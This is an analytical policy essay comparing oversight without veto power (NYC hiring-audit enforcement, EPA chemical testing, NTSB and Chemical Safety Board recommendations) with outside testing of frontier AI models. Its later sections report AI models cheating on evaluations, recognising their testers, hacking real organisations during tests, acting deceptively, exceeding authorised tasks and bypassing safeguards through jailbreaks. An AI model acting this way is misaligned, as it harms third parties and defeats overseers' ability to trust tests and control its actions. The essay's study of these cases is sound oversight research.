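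In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had neither followed its own written procedure nor consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise it lacked. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

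### What it costs to have no test

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. But a published audit with a poor ratio could help applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more.

Suppose an employer has a ratio of 0.70 and thinks there is a 2% chance that the city will impose the maximum fine if the employer posts no audit. Not posting then costs it about $11,000 a year on average. If posting would raise its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, posting costs it $50,000 on average. Posting is cheaper only if the chance of the fine is above about 9%. These risk figures are invented, but a department that found one problem in 32 audits probably did not make many employers fear a fine.

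A chemical company that had never tested an existing product faced no fine until the EPA issued a rule requiring tests, and it could keep selling the chemical in the meantime. For a new chemical, however, the 1976 act required the company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting production. If there was too little information and the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, the EPA could restrict production until better data arrived. The agency did not have to prove harm first, and the company bore any financial losses from the delay.

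The EPA used this power far more often. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, whereas it had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Many of these actions were mild, but the agency had issued orders requiring workplace precautions, further tests or both for more than 1,200 new chemicals. Companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 others, sometimes after officials said they were planning controls.

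Some of these withdrawals may have been a loss to the public. EPA officials told GAO that companies often dropped a new chemical when the agency asked for tests and the market for it was uncertain, because they might never earn back the cost of the tests. A company could keep selling an older and possibly more dangerous chemical without testing it.

The European Union generally makes companies provide health data on both the old and new chemicals they produce, according to another GAO report, *Chemical Regulation*. American manufacturers warned that compulsory testing of new chemicals would reduce research and innovation. Canada and Germany limited that effect by requiring fewer and simpler tests for chemicals that companies make in small quantities.

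## What do accident investigators achieve when they can only recommend?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs only an accident to start an investigation, whereas the EPA has to justify each chemical test rule. Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can only recommend changes, but by its own count, regulators and companies have carried out most of them. Two of its best-known recommendations were carried out only after 12 and 50 years, when a regulator or Congress made them compulsory.

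### Powers and independence

NTSB investigators can take custody of wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. In 2025 the agency's laboratories completed 210 reports on materials and analysed 529 recorders and other devices, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. After an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board held a 33-hour public hearing over three days.

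The NTSB publishes its evidence and reasoning and names a probable cause. It cannot write a safety rule, fine a manufacturer or ground an aircraft design. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it writes, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." The board does hear appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has suspended or revoked, but that gives it no power over products.

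Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA and other safety regulators. In 1974 it made the board "totally separate and independent", because accident investigators may have to criticise the department's own regulators. In January 2024, for example, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and also the FAA, whose inspections had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems of the same type.

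The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The NTSB also asks companies and other recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but it cannot make them. One of its categories for closed recommendations covers those whose recipients never replied.

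### Twelve years to a fuel tank rule

TWA Flight 800 crashed into the Atlantic on July 17, 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Fuel vapour had exploded in the tank at the centre of the wing. Five months later investigators were still considering whether a missile, a bomb or a mechanical failure had ignited the vapour, but they could already propose keeping explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, because that would prevent a vapour explosion in all three cases.

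On December 13, 1996, the NTSB issued recommendation A-96-174, which asked the FAA to require design changes such as nitrogen inerting. Inerting replaces much of the air in a fuel tank with nitrogen so that the fuel vapour cannot burn. The FAA set out the recommendation in the Federal Register (1997) the following April. The NTSB first classified the FAA's response as unacceptable, then upgraded it to acceptable in its 2000 final report on the crash, although the FAA did not issue a rule until 2008.

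In February 2004 the FAA announced that it had found a workable inerting system and would propose a rule that autumn. AP's *Little Progress Made on Aircraft Fuel Tank Flammability* reported in 2005 that no proposal had appeared. The FAA proposed a rule later that year, covering more than 3,200 existing passenger jets. The trade site AviationPros reported that the airlines' association and Airbus opposed it and that the industry objected to the cost. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB complained that the rule did too little because it left out cargo aircraft and outer-wing tanks.

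The final rule took effect on September 19, 2008, almost 12 years after the recommendation. The FAA (2008) limited how flammable a tank could be and let manufacturers choose how to meet the limit, noting that several methods were now commercially feasible. The board said the rule was a response to A-96-174 (AviationPros, *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*, 2008).

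The delay probably ended mainly because the technology became cheaper. The danger had been clear since 1996, but until 2004 opponents could say that nobody had a practical remedy. The NTSB kept calling for action during those years, and the FAA then had the authority to impose the remedy over the airlines' objections.

### Fifty years to automatic train control

Positive train control stops a train before it can hit another, pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. The NTSB says it called for the technology for more than 50 years, beginning with a fatal collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. Railway Age points out that in the first recommendation, issued on October 23, 1970, the NTSB only asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether it was feasible to require some form of automatic control where passenger trains meet. The regulator could have satisfied that request with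 a report, without equipping any trains.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress made positive train control compulsory 34 days later. The NTSB did not publish its report until January 2010, so the report cannot have persuaded Congress. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, a disaster moved Congress to act, and officials who had studied the problem for years already had a remedy.

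The railways were then slow to comply. The original deadline was 2015, but Congress moved it to 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020. Sumwalt (2018), testifying as the NTSB's chairman nearly three years after the original deadline, complained that the railways had not finished. In January 2021 the NTSB (2021) closed three recommendations, to Metra, Canadian National and CSX, as "acceptable action". By then the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that the technology could have prevented.

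### What the acceptance rate measures

The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients carried out 82% of them. According to its annual report, it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, so 90% were acceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower counts for that year, 67 and 9 (88% acceptable), perhaps because the annual report counts a recommendation once for every recipient.

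These rates leave out recommendations that remain open, including those whose recipients are refusing to act. The annual report gives figures for the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
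| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway agency had a 100% acceptance rate in 2025, while 62 recommendations to which it had responded unacceptably remained open. The recommendations in the last column accumulated over many years, so they shouldn't be added to one year's closures to calculate a new rate. But the NTSB decides when to close a recommendation, and an agency's refusal doesn't count against the 82% as long as the NTSB keeps pressing the agency.

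The rate also varies by recipient. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. In nearly a quarter of cases, the NTSB had closed the recommendation as unacceptable or replaced it after another crash.

Even a complete count of acceptances would be a poor measure of influence. Investigators know what a regulator is likely to accept, and may ask for a study when they want a rule. The acceptance rate also weights every request equally. If a regulator agrees to reword nine manuals and refuses one expensive safety system, its acceptance rate is 90%, even if the system would have saved more lives than all nine changes. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, concedes in the annual report that the board's full impact is hard to quantify because success means accidents that don't happen.

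Some of the accepted changes would have come anyway. The three railways whose recommendations the NTSB closed in 2021 were complying with a federal law. Within 37 days of the collision near Reagan National, which killed 67 people, the board issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, but after so many deaths in the capital, he might well have closed the route without them.

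Acceptance rates can also miss some of the board's influence, because companies often fix a fault during an investigation, before the board makes a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025. But its definition includes actions that began independently of an investigation, so the figure can also include changes the board did not prompt.

The most expensive recommendations from the Washington collision have moved more slowly than the urgent ones. The final report, issued in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, including one to require cockpit equipment that receives other aircraft's position signals. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that in simulations this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before impact. The Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero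 Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (2026). In July the NTSB said the country was no closer to closing many of the serious safety gaps.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990, modelling it on the NTSB. The CSB began work in 1998. It investigates explosions and toxic leaks at industrial plants and recommends changes. It has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators later adopted many of them, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. Without an adoption rate, this record is harder to assess than the NTSB's, and it has the same problems of interpretation.

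The CSB has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. The White House argues that it duplicates the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke a rule, while the CSB investigates why the accident happened and can find causes that no rule covers. For example, after a fatal leak at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB pointed to poor planning, poor communication and deferred maintenance.

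President Trump's budgets have repeatedly proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board. In June 2025, the administration planned to end its funding by September 30, 2026, and the board had to request zero dollars, The Spokesman-Review reported. Congress refused and gave the board $14 million in January 2026. According to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026), this was the fifth such request that Congress turned down.

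The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* again requests no funding. In May 2026, while that proposal was before Congress, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. OPB (2026) reported that the CSB might run out of money before it could finish investigating. A House bill would give the board $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. President Trump signed a stopgap law on September 2 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026), but it funds the government only through December 11.

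Besides its money problems, the board has lacked a quorum since July 2025 because only two of its five seats are filled. Both members' terms expire in February 2027. A president can leave seats empty even if Congress refuses to close the board.

### Where the influence comes from

The NTSB's first advantage is access. An airline cannot avoid an investigation the way a firm can avoid bad test results by not testing, because the crash is public knowledge and investigators have a right to the evidence whether or not the airline consents.

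The board's technical reputation also helps. Foreign authorities and companies sent it 38 recorders in 2025, and few laboratories can recover data from badly damaged ones. Regulators must reply to the board's recommendations, and because the board publishes its reasoning, a regulator that rejects one has to dispute specific evidence in public.

But the duty to reply cannot by itself explain the NTSB's record. The law that created the CSB imposes a similar duty on the EPA and the Department of Labor, which have 180 days to answer, and the 197 unacceptable responses to the NTSB show that an agency can answer and still refuse. The CSB also publishes its reasoning. The clearest differences between the two boards are the NTSB's larger size and stronger political support. That support may come partly from members of Congress flying often and rarely being exposed to the hazards of chemical plants.

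Both boards also depend on regulators with binding powers. By 2006 the FAA had issued more than 100 directives on fuel tanks, which are the kind of corrective order that some people now propose for AI. An airline that expects such an order has a reason to act on a recommendation early. Companies have less reason to follow the CSB's advice if the EPA weakens its rules on chemical accidents, and the board has warned that the rollback now under way would be "a significant step backwards".

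### Learning after the harm

The NTSB usually starts work after an accident. Before TWA 800, it had investigated or helped to investigate two other fuel tank explosions on commercial aircraft, but only the third explosion led to recommendation A-96-174. Reporting systems for AI incidents have the same weakness unless they also collect near misses.

Investigators can learn as much from near misses as from disasters. Nobody died when the panel blew out of the Boeing 737-9, yet the investigation produced 19 new recommendations. But investigators can learn this way only if the first failure is visible, leaves evidence, and is small enough that there is still time to prevent a worse one.

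## What has frontier AI testing without a veto achieved so far?

Most outside testers of frontier AI can examine a model before its release only if the developer agrees, whereas accident investigators have a legal right to examine wreckage. The testers' work has led developers to repair safeguards, correct risk reports and search their own records more carefully. There is much less evidence that it has changed a decision to release a model or reduced harm.

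### What developers must do and what they choose to do

British law doesn't require developers to give their models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so the institute relies on agreements. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in September 2025, expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind that December, and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. It signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 under an earlier name.

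The institutes can test a model without its developer's agreement if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it run. Anyone can download such a model, just as crash testers can buy a car.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to these models before they release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework on time. The Federation objects that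 the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Customers and investors cannot punish a developer for test results they never see, so these tests can only influence developers through officials. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, but they may have other ways to put pressure on developers. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, and the models returning in July "with the government in the loop". If that account is right, the government held something close to a veto over one developer, and other developers may have cooperated with that in mind.

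Three states have imposed some legal duties on frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

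| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI agreements | No | Lends models to government testers |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Gives the government up to 30 days with models above a secret threshold |
| SB 53, California | Yes, since January 2026 | Publishes and follows a safety framework, and reports serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, from January 2027 | Has similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
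| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Undergoes a yearly third-party audit if its revenue exceeds $500 million |

SB 53 does not require developers to submit models to anyone for testing. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' statements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

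### How long the testers get

UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has therefore met the first criterion for achievement, which the EPA failed to meet for most chemicals. But the institute cannot choose when it gets a model. In 2025, Google told *Time* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. The British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, but they published their reports after both models were on sale.

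The institute's most striking result came from a test that lasted four days. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, built for testing whether an AI model can break in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

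| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even 78% would be alarming for an attack that costs $168 and needs no human help.

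AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the institute published its results on December 1. By then OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest category. The institute's results supported that rating but did not reveal a danger that OpenAI had missed. Independent confirmation is still useful to the public, because a developer has reasons to understate its model's dangers or exaggerate its power.

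The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Crash testers had years to toughen a test before nearly every car earned the top score, but on their first attempt these models solved a network that had taken five months to build. The institute also has to make sure its tests measure ability rather than cheating. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another experiment, it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide its own identity from the agent. OpenClaw worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that can identify its tester could in principle behave better in tests than with customers, much as manufacturers designed low-tar cigarettes to do better in tests than in use.

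### What readers of a risk report cannot check

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low, and METR, a nonprofit, reviews them. Anthropic revised its first such report several times while METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second.

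METR's review in May 2026 was harsher. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and had questions that were too coarse, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then prepared a corrected version.

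In August 2026 Anthropic published its second full risk report, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages and raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and an outsider without access to its systems would have had little chance of finding it.

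METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left examples out of the public version that made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of that version would have been too reassured, with no way to tell.

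The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, though it can remove confidential facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

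One figure that METR could publish shows what a private report may add to a public one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below 2, so the public statement was true of this indicator, but it gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

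*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but METR has published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic, and the company responded by giving it more access. That record comes from one company that volunteered for scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a developer with more to hide could decline to take part.

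### Repairs after outside tests

The best evidence that outside testers changed a product comes from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a web browser. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it found the flaws in the released product.

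UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching only that vulnerability.

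The effect of testing is easier to judge here than it was for factories or mines. If a tester reports a specific flaw and the developer fixes it the next day, the report almost certainly caused the repair, though someone else might have found the same flaw later. The accounts of these repairs come mostly from the companies, which had an interest in advertising quick repairs and could leave out slow ones. The repairs did not make safeguards secure in general. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

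Preparing for outside scrutiny can also turn up problems. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious as the four.

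METR had not yet examined those transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to hand its records to someone else, much as some factories first added up their emissions when they had to report them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) lists changes the company had made over the previous month. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. UK AISI had reported an incident of its own with Claude Mythos 5 on August 4, so the changes followed both Anthropic's own findings and a government report. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each contributed. The company had reason to act on its own findings alone, since it had to notify the organisations its models had attacked.

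### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, and the *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

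So the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. The same was true earlier, on August 7, when OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). SB 53 did not create OpenAI's risk categories, which the company had adopted years before the law took effect.

Outside pressure may still have influenced what OpenAI thought it could risk releasing. In July, an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI firm. On August 18, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported. Independent testers were also finding that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, exceeded its instructions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Gooding, describes some of their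 findings. On September 28, UK AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will later install.

OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 the same day, so the published evaluation can hardly have caused it, though the institute may have shared its findings earlier. It is more likely that OpenAI was influenced by the expectation that outsiders would find the fault its own tests had found in the new model, since it knew they were looking for exactly that fault. Its estimate of *p*, the chance of exposure in the earlier sum, must have been high.

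SB 53 gave OpenAI another reason for caution. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes a safety framework and then releases a model in breach of it. The maximum fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a public case would give customers and legislators an official finding against it. Even without the law, OpenAI might not have released the model.

The decision was also a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model than under the original plan. The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay because of its own test results, but we can't tell from it what the developer would do if the fix took a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

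### Are developers keeping to SB 53?

A law that punishes firms for breaking their own published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, accuses Anthropic of promising less for this reason. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the charge that, besides its main safety policy, Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the document is necessary for flexibility and that the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed.

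Both men may be right. A developer can reasonably want to change its safety methods without risking a lawsuit, but the state can then enforce only the weaker document. If other developers do the same, nearly all could comply fully with SB 53 without any becoming safer. The number of published frameworks would therefore be a poor measure of the law's effect.

The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about a month after the duties began. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated high for cyber risk, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy. The dispute was over what OpenAI had meant in its framework. As far as is publicly known, the attorney general has not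 fined anyone under the law.

Transparency scores are weak evidence too. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies' disclosures from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed some of their criteria. SB 53's duties began only in January 2026, so the fall suggests voluntary disclosure was weakening before the law took effect. These scores cannot show whether the law reversed that decline.

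Some developers later disclosed a great deal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses passages of Anthropic's August report about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and about training that directly rewarded misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had been publishing such reports since 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so its openness is hard to attribute to the law.

Incident reports are even harder to assess because the law keeps them confidential. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so until then the public cannot know how many reports, if any, it has received.

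The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July would probably not have qualified, so its disclosure looks largely voluntary.

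In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government was not told until September. How badly OpenAI behaved depends partly on when it discovered the breach. But even full compliance with California's SB 53 might not have helped Australia. A breach that causes no death, injury or catastrophe probably falls outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, and a developer that did report it would have told an office in California.

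### Fewer break-ins, or just more reports?

Nobody has a reliable count of the harm frontier models have caused over time. A rise in disclosed incidents from 2025 to 2026 could mean that models caused more incidents or that developers searched harder for them. Anthropic's fourth break-in, for example, happened in January but became known only in August. Models also became more capable and took on more work over those months, so even a reliable count would not isolate the effect of testing.

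UK AISI's cyber results might reduce harm without changing any model, because defenders can use them too. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That advice could prevent attacks using any developer's models, including models that criminals download and run themselves. But in early December the advice was only days old, and nobody had measured how many organisations had followed it.

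Testing has also caused some harm. Unlike a crash test, a test of a hacking model can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's four break-ins happened during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner, and the agent that hacked Hugging Face was also being tested. In another incident, UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off, and AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this itself and has since changed the security of its tests.

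## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI evaluation mandates?

A law that made frontier AI testing compulsory would give testers access to a model whether or not its developer agreed. But in the earlier cases, access alone did not determine whether products became safer. Crash scores and tar ratings both reached the public, yet only crash scores were accompanied by safer products. Whether AI tests would do as well as crash tests depends on who the models can hurt, how quickly the models change and how much people can trust the results.

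### Who gets hurt, and who can punish the developer?

Buyers rewarded safer cars because they would be riding in them. Most of the harm that AI bills address would fall on people other than the buyer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The victims of an engineered disease or an attack on a hospital's computers may never have used the model. In this respect AI is more like a chemical plant than a car, and buyers have less reason to reward safety.

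Some faults do harm customers. A company whose coding agent exceeds its instructions may lose files or money, so publishing how often agents do this could work much as crash-test scores did. Many of these customers employ engineers who can read a technical report, which gives AI disclosure an advantage over toxic-release data, whose readers were mostly households.

Market pressure is less effective against hacking ability than against unsafe cars, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps it find flaws in a customer's own software. A poor crash score doesn't help a carmaker sell cars, but an alarming cyber result might help a developer sell its model.

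OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that federal agencies refuse to use any frontier system without a recognised safety evaluation. This would use the government's purchasing power on behalf of people who don't buy these systems themselves. However, the ban would still allow agencies to use a system that was evaluated and did badly.

### Fast repairs and permanent harm

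OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, while carmakers needed three or four years to design a new model. AI developers can respond to a bad result unusually quickly, but the same speed makes test results go out of date. METR's October assessment of Anthropic concerned the risk in July, and a test rule that took five years, as some of the EPA's did, would arrive several generations of AI models too late.

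Developers can also withdraw a product faster than a car manufacturer can, provided it runs on computers they control. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours.

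In 1937 FDA staff could go from pharmacy to pharmacy collecting the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Nobody can recall an AI model this way once its weights are public or a copy has been stolen. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about a weapon someone has already designed with its help.

Publication is another weak point. A crash score helps buyers and endangers nobody, but a full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and details of how a developer speeds up its research could help its rivals. Readers of AI test results, unlike readers of crash scores, will therefore often have to trust a summary.

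### Tests that models recognise

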